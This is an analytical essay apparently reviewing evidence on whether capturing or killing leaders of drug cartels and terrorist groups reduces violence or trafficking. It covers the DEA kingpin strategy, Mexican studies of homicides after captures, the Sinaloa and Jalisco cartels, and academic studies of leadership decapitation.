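The agencies that report tonnes of cocaine seized also report the traffickers they have caught, and since the early 1990s they have given most prominence to leaders. In 1992 the DEA adopted what it called the kingpin strategy. Its headquarters took control of major investigations and chose a limited number of targets for intensive work, according to a chapter of the agency's official history (DEA, 2026). Researchers often call the approach "decapitation". Both terms usually mean killing or capturing an organisation's leaders, although the DEA's original plan was broader.

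### From a strategy to a list

Robert Bonner led the DEA from 1990 to 1993. In a lecture transcribed in DEA's *The Kingpin Strategy* (2012), he complained that officials in Washington thought the strategy was only about catching leaders. He listed six things that a large trafficking organisation depends on: raw materials, production, distribution, cash flow, assets and communications. The DEA meant to attack all six at once and keep up the pressure, which would make the leader, his possible successors and his specialists easier to find. Bonner argued that the organisation would collapse once they were gone, because couriers and gunmen are easy to replace but only a handful of lieutenants can take over from a leader.

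His main example was José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, a leader of Colombia's Medellín cartel. Colombian police dug up his financial records on one of his ranches, and a team led by the DEA identified his bank accounts within 24 hours. Foreign governments froze more than $200 million. Rodríguez Gacha, on the run and out of cash, had to contact people to arrange a drug deal, and the police found and killed him. The case fits the plan well, but Rodríguez Gacha died in December 1989, before the DEA adopted it.

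The official history reproduces a wanted poster for Pablo Escobar, the cartel's best-known leader, and his entourage. Crosses mark the faces of the dead and bars mark the captured. Police killed Escobar in December 1993. *The Kingpin Fallacy* (Wrate and Saul, 2026) reports that two years later they arrested the brothers who led the Cali cartel, which had become Colombia's dominant trafficking organisation after his death.

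Whether the strategy worked in Colombia depends on the measure. Bonner wanted to destroy organisations that threatened the state, such as the Medellín cartel. It murdered dozens of officials, and in 1991 a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians, as the cartel had wanted. Bonner argues that the cartels' power over Colombia's institutions ended with them. But Wrate and Saul cite UN estimates that cocaine production rose from 92 tonnes in 1990 to 2,664 in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the cartels of 1990 also processed coca from Peru and Bolivia. The DEA put their exports in the early 1990s at 500 to 800 tons a year. Even compared with 800 tons, output has more than tripled.

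In 2002 the US Justice Department began a list of the trafficking organisations it considered most important, the Consolidated Priority Organization Targets, and its agencies reported how many they had "disrupted" or "dismantled". A dismantled organisation had lost its leadership, finances and supply network so completely that it could not rebuild. Disruption required only some impediment to normal operation, such as a change of leader or trafficking methods. Dismantling is a demanding effect measure, provided someone checks a few years later that the organisation has not come back. Disruption is close to an activity measure, because arresting a leader is itself a change of leader. It would also include a switch from speedboats to shipping containers, which makes it similar to the Pentagon's "systemic friction".

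President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, sent the army against Mexico's cartels, and in March 2009 his government published its own list of the country's 37 most wanted traffickers. By January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them, twice as many leaders as the two previous governments had caught. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures. Other activity measures would have made the same campaign look like a failure. From 2007 to 2012 Mexico seized 20 per cent less cocaine than in the previous six years and destroyed 38 per cent less marijuana and opium poppy.

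A fixed list of targets leaves out the leaders who replace them. If every captured leader has a successor within a month, the government can cross off all 37 names and still face 37 leaders. If each capture splits an organisation in two, the government may face 74. The next president, Enrique Peña Nieto, drew up a list of 122 priority targets, and by 2018 his government had captured or killed more than 100 of them. Mexico's homicide rate that year was well above its 2011 peak.

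Wrate and Saul cite a count by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, in which the number of criminal groups rose from 76 to 205 in the decade after 2010. The organisation's analysts identified the groups by reading Mexican blogs about the drug trade, so part of the increase may reflect better coverage. They also found higher murder rates in municipalities with more groups.

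### How an arrest can lead to more killing

Calderón and colleagues describe four ways in which leadership removal can increase violence.

After a leader's arrest, cartel members may fight over the succession. Cartels recruit mainly with the promise of money, so many people want the post, and no court can decide who gets it.

Rivals may also attack a group that has lost its leader. Traffickers who share a territory cannot enforce an agreement in court, so a truce lasts only while each side expects to lose too much by fighting. When a government removes one side's leader, the other side can expect to lose less. Traffickers fight mainly over ports, airfields and border crossings, because whoever holds them can smuggle drugs and tax other smugglers. In January 2008 the authorities arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, whose organisation was allied with the Sinaloa cartel. The alliance broke up and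 the two sides went to war.

Arresting a cartel's leaders may lead its local cells to extort and kidnap residents. Senior figures have some interest in keeping their gunmen from such crimes, and a cell that has lost its lieutenant may find them easier than moving drugs over long distances, which takes a large network. In Tijuana, though, an arrest had the opposite effect. One faction of the local cartel favoured kidnapping and the other wanted to concentrate on drugs. After police caught the leader of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, his rival regained control and restrained the kidnappers.

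Finally, the cartel may retaliate against the state, either as a warning or in the hope that the government will blame a competitor. Fights between cartels and the state accounted for less than a tenth of the deaths in the government's database, too few for Calderón and colleagues to estimate how much these deaths increase after captures.

### What the studies compared

Comparing murders before and after an arrest is not enough, because governments tend to pursue leaders where violence is already rising. Alejandro Poiré, who was President Calderón's security spokesman, made this argument in 2011 with a co-author. In their view turf wars drew in the government, and critics had confused the response with the cause. Researchers therefore estimate:

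effect = change where a leader fell − change in comparable places over the same months

Calderón and colleagues identified 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. They counted murders from death certificates, because officials decide which deaths to label "drug-related" and may have reasons to mislabel them. To separate cartel killings from others, they tested more than a million combinations of age and sex groups and found that murders of men aged 15 to 39 tracked the official drug-related figures most closely.

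They made the comparison in two ways. The first used only municipalities that lost a leader and relied on differences in when the losses happened. The second compared each of these municipalities with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of places with no captures whose murder counts had followed a similar path over the previous five and a half years.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, studied only the first capture from each of the five main organisations, between August 2007 and December 2008. They used data that other researchers had extracted from web pages to map where each organisation had operated before the campaign, then compared murder rates in its territory with rates elsewhere. The two teams worked independently, according to the Cato Institute.

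| Place and period | Calderón and colleagues | Lindo and Padilla-Romo |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality of the capture, first six months | +31 to 37% | about +60 to 80% |
| Same municipality, later | No clear rise | Rise lasts at least a year |
| Neighbouring municipalities | +30 to 34% after six months, in murders of people other than young men | +28% in the first six months, where the same organisation operated |
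| More distant municipalities with the same organisation | Not estimated | +7% at first, +18% after a year |

The timing in Calderón and colleagues' results fits their theory. Cartel killings rose at once, as they would in a fight over succession or territory. Murders of other people in neighbouring municipalities rose later, as expected if cartels gradually lost control of local cells.

Much of the difference between the two local estimates probably comes from what each team treated as an event. A first capture can make later ones more likely, and Lindo and Padilla-Romo deliberately left the effects of those later captures in their estimate. Calderón and colleagues averaged over 18 removals, some of which hit organisations that had already split. They also left out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of all drug-related killings, because no mix of other places resembled it. Including the city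 made their estimates much larger.

Both studies control for lasting differences between municipalities and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month. The synthetic twins also control for earlier trends in murder. Lindo and Padilla-Romo allow for statewide changes in a given year and for the campaign's effects on all cartel territory. Murders did not rise unusually before a capture in either study, which counts against Poiré's explanation. Lindo and Padilla-Romo also found no change in domestic violence or infant mortality, so general deterioration in these places is an unlikely cause. The extra victims were mostly men aged 15 to 59, the people most likely to work for a cartel.

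The evidence still rests on few events. Calderón and colleagues' narrower comparison uses 13 municipalities. They convert the model's coefficient, β, into a percentage with

change in murders = e<sup>β</sup> − 1

For leaders, β is 0.272, which gives 31 per cent. Its standard error is 0.12, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 4 to 66 per cent. Lindo and Padilla-Romo's local estimate depends on only five captures. Neither method can fully rule out that an organisation was already splitting and that the split helped the police catch the leader, for instance because an internal rival gave the leader away.

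Lindo and Padilla-Romo calculate that the five first captures led to 11,626 additional homicides, about 17 per cent of all homicides in the period. Their yearly figures are roughly 600 for 2007, 3,000 for 2008, 3,900 for 2009 and 4,100 for 2010. The total includes the smaller increases across each organisation's wider territory, so it depends heavily on the map of where each organisation operated. They think errors in that map make their estimate too low. Wrate and Saul mistakenly give the same total for 2007 to 2015.

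Studies using other data reached broadly similar conclusions. Dickenson, in *Leadership Removal in Mexican Drug-Trafficking Organizations*, tracked monthly drug-related murders in 11 states and found that 25 leadership removals generally preceded increases. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found a brief fall in violence followed by a longer rise as groups split and new ones formed. The fall appeared only when a mid-level figure was arrested rather than killed. This is compatible with the immediate rise that Calderón and colleagues found after the loss of top leaders. García-Ponce (2026), in *El Mencho’s Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, points out that a leader in prison may still settle some disputes, whereas a death leaves nobody in charge.

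A government that looks only at the weeks after an arrest can mistake a brief dip for success. In August 2020 Mexican forces caught José Antonio Yépez, whose gang stole fuel and sold drugs in the state of Guanajuato. The president and his security minister soon pointed out that murders there had declined. Murders fell from 402 in July to 351 in August, then rose again in September, according to Mexico News Daily's *Violence continues in Guanajuato despite cartel boss's capture*.

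### The case for removing leaders

Murder counts measure harm from the campaign, but not how much cocaine or fentanyl a cartel can move. Lindo and Padilla-Romo acknowledge that the government had other aims, including establishing the rule of law. The strongest evidence that arresting leaders affects trafficking comes from the case of Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the former Sinaloa leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, whom Mexican forces captured in January 2023. *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* (2026), by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, links his capture to sharp but temporary falls in fentanyl seizures and American overdose deaths that spring. The institute attributes a later jump in seizures to rival factions rebuilding production.

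This is one case, and falling seizures are an ambiguous sign. The turning point the institute identifies also came several months before the date the White House gives for the start of the fall in overdose deaths. Evidence from several countries also suggests that removing leaders has a temporary effect at most. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn’t reduce drug flows or violence* (2026) summarises research by the political scientist Charles Brockett, which found that removing leaders in Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala broke up large organisations, but trafficking stayed level or dipped and recovered.

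Analysts could settle the point by comparing monthly purity and wholesale prices in cities that one cartel supplies with those in cities that its competitors supply. If Guzmán's capture cut production, fentanyl should have become weaker or more expensive first where Sinaloa was the main source. Any benefit would have to be weighed against deaths in Mexico, and would go mostly to Americans.

Removing mid-level figures may work better than removing leaders. Mexico's homicide rate rose from about 8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 23 in 2011, then fell to 17 in 2014. Writing in Good Authority in 2015, Phillips thought a shift towards mid-level targets had contributed to the fall, though he did not know how much. The rate later rose again under Peña Nieto, which weakens that explanation. Calderón and colleagues found that capturing lieutenants had no clear effect on violence locally, but that cartel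 killings rose by 25 to 52 per cent, depending on the data, within six months in neighbouring municipalities with a port, an airport or a border crossing.

Bonner's distinction between people who are easy and hard to replace suggests a more direct test. For each kind of target, such as a chemist, an accountant or the head of a border town, analysts could record how long the post stayed empty and how long shipments took to recover. If a chemist takes eight months to replace and a regional boss takes two weeks, the chemist is the better target, even if he is unknown to the public.

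Leaving the most powerful criminals alone also denies their victims justice, and others may conclude that enough gunmen will keep them safe. Phillips expected that recapturing El Chapo after his 2015 escape would do little to reduce violence, but still thought Mexico should of course try. There is some evidence that punishment changes behaviour. According to the DEA's history, Cali's leaders saw what had happened to Medellín's, avoided public violence and posed as honest businessmen. Colombia then pursued them less aggressively, and they grew rich. Pressure aimed at violence may therefore reduce it but leave the drug trade intact. A comparative study by Benjamin Lessing, which Calderón and colleagues cite, found that crackdowns work better when the state reserves its harshest treatment for cartels that use violence.

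The benefits of ending impunity would show up in convictions for murder and kidnapping, the number of officials cartels kill, and how often prosecutors convict politicians who protect traffickers. Removing leaders may do little by itself to stop such protection. In Colombia, Escobar counted as a prisoner from June 1991, but he ran his business from a prison that his own men helped guard.

### Sinaloa after July 2024

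On 25 July 2024 American agents arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, who had co-founded the Sinaloa cartel, and Joaquín Guzmán López, another of El Chapo's sons, after the two landed in the United States on a small plane. Guzmán López had betrayed Zambada, and on 9 September their two factions went to war.

Murders in the state of Sinaloa rose from 44 in August to 142 in September, according to Al Jazeera's *Decapitating cartels?*. In 2025 there were 1,657, or about 138 a month, roughly three times the August figure. A local group that searches for missing people estimates that 5,800 people have disappeared since July 2024 and thinks the true number is probably higher.

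The connection is easier to trace here than in the statistical studies, because the war was between the betrayed man's faction and that of the family that betrayed him. But the arrest resulted from the cartel's divisions as well as helping to cause the war. Lettieri stresses in *Kingpin Strategy*, a short review of the research, that criminal groups also split without government action and that an established successor can keep violence roughly level. If Zambada had died of old age, the same factions might have fought, perhaps later or less fiercely. The American authorities could count the arrest of one of the world's most wanted traffickers as a success that same day, six weeks before its main harm began to appear in Mexico.

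Rivals have also joined the fighting. Horrell (2026) reports in *Violence in Zacatecas, Mexico Surges as CJNG and Mayiza Clash* that by September 2026 the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and Zambada's faction were fighting in Zacatecas, a state on the route north, where a car bomb had exploded.

### Jalisco after February 2026

The Jalisco cartel rose partly because the government had removed other traffickers. It formed in 2010 after Mexican forces killed a Sinaloa cartel leader, and it later gained as the government removed its competitors. On 22 February 2026 Mexican special forces, using American intelligence, found its leader, Nemesio "El Mencho" Oseguera Cervantes, in the town of Tapalpa. He was wounded and died on the way to hospital in Mexico City.

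The operation and its immediate aftermath killed at least 73 people, according to Miami New Times' *Violent Aftermath Of El Mencho Killing Follows Pattern* (2026). Twenty-five of the dead were members of the National Guard. Cartel members burned vehicles and blocked roads in 20 states, which is the clearest recent case of retaliation against the state. The next day Donald Trump told Congress that "we've also taken down one of the most sinister cartel kingpins of all." Wilson Center's *The Killing of "El Mencho"* (2026) gives a better defense of the operation, calling it a justified response to a cartel that relied on spectacular violence and evidence that the Mexican state had become more capable.

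In March García-Ponce wrote that regional commanders might divide the territory peacefully, the cartel might break into warring factions, or the government might follow up with a systematic campaign against the cartel's finances, commanders and political allies. Based on past research, factional war was the most likely outcome. Janes (2026), a defence intelligence company, also thought the risk of fragmentation would very likely grow during the year.

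So far the Jalisco cartel has not had a war of succession like Sinaloa's. In June Mexico's security secretary said that the cartel still had its regional leaders (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). Counts of violent incidents, drawn mainly from news reports, fell 41 per cent in Jalisco between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, against 19 per cent nationally. In August, Courrier international's *Mexique : que reste-t-il du Cártel Jalisco Nouvelle Génération ?* (2026) described the cartel as apparently weakened by arrests and security operations. But in November it was still active in the southern state of Guerrero and trying to expand there through alliances with local groups, according to *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026).

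Incidents in Jalisco were already falling in 2025, so the later fall is poor evidence that his death reduced violence. A cartel that dominates its home state can also avoid violence while soldiers are nearby. The cartel's loose structure of semi-independent regional groups may have spared it a fight over who would replace him, which would fit Lettieri's point about succession.

Some killings may also have become harder to detect. Official murder figures in Jalisco fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025 while disappearances rose by 231 per cent, according to a university report that Wrate and Saul cite. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state records 900 murders and 100 disappearances one year. After the same changes, it would record 600 murders and 331 disappearances. If every missing person were dead, killings would have fallen by only 7 per cent, from 1,000 to 931. Some missing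 people are alive, so the true fall would be between 7 and 33 per cent. A murder count depends on finding bodies, and in 2025 volunteers searching for missing relatives found human remains and suspected makeshift crematoria at a Jalisco ranch that the authorities had already secured.

A fair test of the February operation would count disappearances as well as murders, cover every state where the cartel operates, and run for longer. Calderón and colleagues found a local increase within six months, and Jalisco has passed that point without an obvious surge. But Lindo and Padilla-Romo found that the largest increases in an organisation's distant territories came more than a year after the capture, which for the Jalisco cartel means after late February 2027.

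## Killed-leader lists after 11 September 2001

On 16 October 2003 the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, sent four senior colleagues a memo, later printed by the Hoover Institution, about the campaign against al-Qaeda and its allies. He asked whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than religious schools and radical clerics were recruiting and training. This was the crossover question from Vietnam, and he admitted that nobody could answer it: "Today, we lack metrics to know if we are winning or losing."

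Rumsfeld had lists of names, and his memo reported "reasonable progress" in capturing or killing the 55 most wanted Iraqis, slower progress against Taliban leaders and mixed results against al-Qaeda. After the memo leaked, his aides said it was meant to provoke debate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rumsfeld's "Long, Hard Slog"*. For most of the next 15 years, officials who wanted to show progress cited the number of leaders and fighters they had removed.

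### Wanted lists and the share of leaders removed

The 55 Iraqis were senior figures in Saddam Hussein's government, and the American military printed them on a deck of playing cards for its troops. The troops caught or killed most of them within the year, including Saddam, the ace of spades, in December 2003. But American military deaths in Iraq rose from 486 in 2003 to 849 in 2004. Many of the people organising the new insurgency were not in the deck because they had never held high office in the fallen government. One of them was Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian who came to lead al-Qaeda in Iraq.

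In January 2004 President George W. Bush told Congress that the United States and its allies had captured or killed nearly two-thirds of al-Qaeda's known leaders, and during that autumn's election campaign he put the share at three-quarters. As with Mexico's list of 37 traffickers, the figure depends heavily on whether analysts count successors. Suppose they know of 30 leaders, 20 are captured or killed, and al-Qaeda replaces all 20. If analysts add the successors to the list, the share is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. If they leave the successors out, the share is two-thirds and can never fall.

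Officials or reporters described four men captured or killed between 2003 and 2010 as al-Qaeda's "number three". Pakistani agents caught Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in March 2003, and Abu Faraj al-Libi was caught in May 2005. Hamza Rabia was killed in late 2005 and Mustafa Abu al-Yazid in May 2010. Some of these men mattered a great deal, and Mohammed had planned the attacks of 11 September. But each announcement after the first also showed that al-Qaeda had refilled the post.

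### Raid totals in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) published running totals of its night raids. In August 2010 it reported that special operations forces had killed or captured 365 insurgent leaders in 90 days, captured 1,355 other fighters and killed 1,031.

In *A Knock on the Door* (2011), Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, two researchers then based in Kandahar, tested how much such figures meant. They recorded the raids described in all 3,771 press releases that ISAF issued between 1 December 2009 and 30 September 2011. In *More data on 'Kill-Capture' Raids* (2011), Strick van Linschoten counted the raids individually and found no decline in early 2011. The number of releases fell in that period, but one release often covered several raids.

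ISAF's wording was a bigger problem than its totals. Its press officers sometimes used "leader" and "facilitator" interchangeably, although a facilitator could be someone whose house insurgents were thought to have used. One release from September 2010 called a man arrested in Uruzgan province both a leader and a facilitator. Strick van Linschoten told a reporter that ISAF's definition of a leader was "so broad as to be meaningless", according to Common Dreams (2011). An earlier study of night raids had found that ISAF later released many of the people it had captured and classified as leaders.

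ISAF (2011) objected that nobody could judge battlefield effectiveness from press releases, and complained that the researchers had not consulted it. ISAF was right that press releases are an incomplete record of operations, but the criticism of the word "leader" was about how ISAF itself used it, and missing releases would not change that. ISAF had also been citing totals of leaders killed and captured as evidence that the campaign was succeeding.

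A loose definition of "leader" lets the count rise without any change in the war. If a command removes 100 people a month and calls 10 of them leaders, it can report twice as many leaders the next month by also counting the owners of 10 houses as leaders.

### Counting Islamic State's dead

In 2014 Islamic State, the successor to Zarqawi's group, captured Mosul and much of western Iraq, and an American-led coalition began bombing it. In January 2015 the American ambassador in Baghdad said that the coalition had killed more than 6,000 Islamic State fighters. The defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, who had fought in Vietnam, objected that the United States had counted bodies every day in that war and lost it. Officials still went on to claim 10,000 dead by June 2015, 45,000 by August 2016 and more than 60,000 by February 2017.

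The CIA had estimated in September 2014 that Islamic State had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters. In the summer of 2016, estimates of its remaining strength ran from about 15,000 to 30,000. If the death toll of 45,000 was also correct, the replacement balance gives the number of fighters who must have joined:

replacements = losses + change in strength

At the low end, the group shrank from 31,500 to 15,000 and took in 28,500 replacements. At the high end, it grew from 20,000 to 30,000 and took in 55,000. That is roughly 1,200 to 2,300 recruits a month for two years, ignoring losses to desertion and capture. Foreign volunteers and conscripts may have supplied that many, or analysts may have overestimated the dead or underestimated the living. The coalition could not tell from the death toll which of these had happened.

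Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 and Raqqa, its Syrian capital, that October. Because it had tried to govern cities, the coalition could follow its decline on a map, as commanders had done in Normandy. The bombing probably helped destroy its army, but the loss of territory was better evidence of this than the death toll, at least until the group returned to underground insurgency.

### Four studies and four outcomes

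While officials published totals, political scientists tested whether removing leaders weakened their groups. Jenna Jordan concluded that it usually did not, and summarised her evidence in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa'ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, shortly after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. Two articles in the same issue of *International Security* later reached the opposite conclusion. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed terrorist groups until they ended, and Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, studied wars against insurgents. Rigterink (2021), in *The Wane of Command*, studied drone strikes in Pakistan.

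| Study | Cases | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Whether the group collapsed | 53% of groups that lost leaders collapsed, against 70% of those that never had |
| Price | 204 removals in 207 groups, 1970–2008 | How soon the group ended | Groups that lost leaders were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns since 1975, 46 of them successful | Whether the war ended, or the government won, that year | Ending 27 points likelier and victory 32 points likelier after a success than after a failure |
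| Rigterink | 137 drone strikes aimed at leaders, 2004–2015 | The group's attacks worldwide in the next six months | Attacks up by 48 to 70% in three of the months |

The results can all be true of the same group. For example, an army might kill the leader of a five-year-old group, whose attacks then rise by half for three months while his successor struggles to control it. The war continues, and the group breaks up three years later, when it would otherwise have lasted ten. Rigterink would record a harmful effect and Price a large beneficial one. Johnston would find that the war had not ended that year. By Jordan's 2009 test, as Price describes it, the removal failed because the group survived for more than two years.

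Jordan and Price both studied how groups end, so different definitions of success don't fully explain why their results conflict. Among Price's groups, about 70 per cent of those that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 58 per cent of the others, the reverse of Jordan's pattern. Price considered only the top leader or joint leaders, whereas Jordan included other senior figures. Price also limited his data to groups that had carried out at least four attacks, including a fatal one, apart from a few that major governments had listed as terrorist organisations. He counted a group as finished after two years without a violent attack.

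Neither pair of percentages is a fair test. A group that folds after a year has had little time to lose a leader, whereas one that lasts for 30 years has had plenty. Long-lived groups therefore collect among those that lost leaders, which makes leadership removal look less effective than it is. Price used a survival model to avoid this problem. For every year that a group is still active, the model estimates its chance of ending, and compares groups of the same age:

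chance of ending this year = usual chance at that age × effect of losing a leader × effect of other factors

The other factors include the group's size, ideology and allies, and the wealth of the state it is fighting. Price got the range from 3.6 to 6.7 by running the model with an effect that lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

Price's comparison still has a serious weakness, because police may find it easier to catch the leaders of groups that are already failing, so the failure could have caused the arrest. To check, he looked at groups whose leaders had died of illness or in accidents, since governments had no part in those deaths. These groups were also about 2.5 times as likely to end. This supports his finding, but it is based on at most 16 observations, and the difference was only marginally statistically significant. Jordan raises another objection in her review of both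 articles (Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*). Only 30 per cent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, and if a group collapses ten years after its leader's death, something else may have destroyed it.

### Why missed attempts make a better comparison

Johnston's answer was to compare leaders whom governments caught or killed with leaders whom they tried to remove but missed. Governments tend to strike at leaders when a war is approaching a turning point, so comparing years with and without a removal may only show that dramatic years are dramatic. A hit and a miss both happen at moments when the government thought a strike worthwhile. If luck decides which occurs, the groups whose leaders escaped show roughly what would have happened to the others:

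effect of removal = outcome after a hit − outcome after a miss

Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916 an agent working for the American army poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, and Villa reportedly drank half of it and felt only slightly ill. Johnston also checked whether successful and failed attempts differed in ways that might matter. The governments were about equally rich and democratic, and the fighting took place on similar terrain and at similar distances from the capital. Successful attempts tended to occur in countries about twice as populous as those where attempts failed. That difference could be chance, but he could not rule it out as a cause.

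Raids succeeded 64 per cent of the time and bombs 29 per cent. A government that can raid a hideout may also be stronger in other ways, and so more likely to win whether or not it catches the leader. When Johnston compared only attempts of the same type, his estimate for ending the war rose from 27 points to 29, so the method does not seem to explain the result.

The comparison is therefore stronger evidence than a count of removals, but a gap between successful and failed attempts could arise because successes help or because failures do harm, for instance by killing bystanders. Johnston tried to separate the two effects by matching years with an attempt to similar years without one. Successful attempts raised the chance of the war ending by 28 percentage points, and failed ones had almost no effect. He calls this analysis more speculative because he could match years only on factors he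 could measure.

His results for violence are also less secure than those for the outcome of the war, because they vary so much with the choice of model. In his simplest model, insurgents carried out about 24 per cent more attacks after a successful strike than after a failed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When he allowed for the region and the type of attempt, they carried out about half as many after a successful strike, and when he also allowed for the previous year's attacks, about 80 per cent fewer.

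The 46 successes include several from the same wars. Five involved leaders of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, four of whom the government caught or killed between 1992 and 1994, and seven involved leaders of Sikh separatist groups in India. Johnston allowed for related cases in his margins of error, but a few conflicts still strongly influence the result. Only ten of the successes involved Islamist groups, and most of the data predate the American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. One of the few later successes is the killing of Zarqawi in 2006, and his group's successor captured Mosul eight years later.

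Jordan adds that groups whose leaders escaped one attempt may have lost leaders in others, and that a full assessment must include groups whose leaders were never removed. Johnston did not study middle-ranking commanders because he could not identify them reliably. They made up most of the people in ISAF's totals, so a commander in Kabul could not cite Johnston's findings as evidence that the raids worked.

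Rigterink refined the comparison of hits and misses because drones' chance of hitting their targets changed over the years. If violence was also rising or falling, a simple comparison would mix up the two trends. She therefore measured how each group's attacks changed after a hit and subtracted the change after a miss, allowing for differences between groups and for events that affected all of them at once. Her data came from narratives of about 379 strikes, 137 of them aimed at a particular leader, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*.

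Her explanation is that leaders often restrain their followers. A leader knows that massacring civilians can cost the group its supporters, but a young fighter may want revenge or a reputation. A new leader hiding from drones can't easily meet his men, give orders or punish them. Consistent with this, attacks on civilians and attacks that no group claimed rose most, and groups were more likely to fight among themselves. Something similar happened in Mexico when cartel cells lost their bosses. Attacks on soldiers and attacks that a group claimed also rose, which suggests that groups wanted to show they were still strong.

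Most other work since 2020 has supported more modest claims for leadership removal. Mitt Regan, a law professor, reviewed more than sixty studies and al-Qaeda's own letters for a book, which he summarised in *Do Targeted Strikes Work?* (Modern War Institute). He concluded that the strikes in Pakistan badly weakened al-Qaeda's central leadership and probably reduced the risk of attacks on Western countries, but did not reduce the number of al-Qaeda attacks worldwide, since its affiliates could act without instructions. *Successful for whom?* (Fisher and Becker, 2025) cites growing evidence that killing leaders does not deter terrorists in general, although deterrence was one of the policy's aims.

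### Age, size and bureaucracy

Age is the factor on which the studies of terrorist groups agree best. In Price's model, losing a leader multiplies a group's chance of ending by

e<sup>2.17 − 0.073t</sup>

where t is the group's age in years. A new group is about 8.8 times as likely to end as one of the same age that has kept its leader. After ten years the figure is about 4.2. Price concludes that after 20 years the effect may have vanished, although his formula still gives a factor of 2 at that age. His data probably contain too few old groups to distinguish a factor of 2 from no effect. Jordan also found young groups the most vulnerable, and no group over 40 years old in her data collapsed after losing a leader.

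Johnston found a larger effect in long campaigns than in short ones, 46 points against 28. But he split his cases only at ten years, so an 11-year campaign is grouped with a 40-year one, and just 27 observations came from the longer campaigns. He also measured how long a war had lasted, which can differ from the age of the group fighting it.

Jordan and Price disagree about whether a group's size affects how it responds to losing a leader. In Jordan's data, groups with fewer than 100 members were susceptible to collapse, while those with more than 500 were more likely to survive if they had lost a leader. Price sorted his groups into four size bands and found no difference in how they responded. Their results for religious groups also conflict. Jordan found them resistant to the loss of a leader, whereas Price found them almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing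 one. He thinks this is because religious leaders interpret the group's goals for its members.

Jordan attributes the effect of age and size to bureaucracy. In a group with staff, written rules and a clear hierarchy, members know who takes over, and someone else already knows how to pay the fighters and where the weapons are. Local support also helps a group survive, because it brings in money and recruits no matter who leads. Israel killed two of the top leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, within a month in 2004. Hamas ran schools and social services, and two years later it won the Palestinian elections.

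Price thinks terrorist groups are generally bad at replacing leaders because they work in secret, and so write little down, and because their members follow a cause and often a particular man. Drug cartels, he argues, differ because they can attract a new boss with money. Jordan replies that many terrorist groups also pay their members and keep records. Documents show that al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor developed a bureaucracy despite the risk to their security, which may help explain how the group survived Zarqawi's death.

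Neither author measured bureaucracy directly across the whole set of groups. Age and size serve as proxies, so the statistics fit her theory but also simpler ones. For example, an old group may survive the loss of its leader because weak groups have already collapsed before reaching that age.

### Does a high rate of removal wear down skill?

Defenders of the lists argue that a commander's job takes years to learn, so a campaign that removes commanders quickly enough should leave the group with beginners, even if it fills every post. Defense Priorities' *Reevaluating US targeted killing policy* (2024), from a think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy, accepts part of this argument. Strikes can force groups to promote less experienced people, communicate less and put survival ahead of planning attacks abroad.

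Suppose a group has 100 commanders' posts and takes two months to refill one. If the campaign removes a given share of the serving commanders each month, then

average time in post = 1 ÷ monthly chance of removal

share of posts empty = time to refill ÷ (time to refill + time in post)

At a removal rate of 5 per cent a month, a commander lasts 20 months on average and 9 of the group's 100 posts are empty. If the rate doubles to 10 per cent, he lasts 10 months and 17 posts are empty. The group still has 83 commanders instead of 91, but on average they have half as much experience. Counting only the remaining leaders would miss most of the damage. A list of the dead would not show it either, since it would grow from about 4 or 5 names a month to 8 even if the job took only a week to learn and the lost experience mattered little.

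The argument is plausible, but evidence of lost skill is patchy. Al-Qaeda's letters support it for the group's leadership in Pakistan. Jordan reports that killing Hamas leaders may have made its attacks less deadly but more frequent, a pattern that a shortage of expertise might produce. But Rigterink found that groups carried out more attacks worldwide after a drone killed their leader, and that a fall in the attacks' deadliness could not explain the increase. Her work also suggests that inexperience can make a group more violent, because an inexperienced leader who can't plan a complicated bombing may also be unable to stop his men from shooting people in a market.

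Most of the research is on single removals, so it doesn't directly test the argument about many removals in quick succession. The closest evidence comes from the studies of Pakistan that Regan reviewed, most of which found fewer attacks and deaths for one to four weeks in places where drones had struck. Some of that decline came from fighters changing their behaviour to avoid the next strike, and sustaining the decline required constant surveillance and further strikes. This looks more like suppression that lasts as long as the pressure does than a permanent loss of skill.

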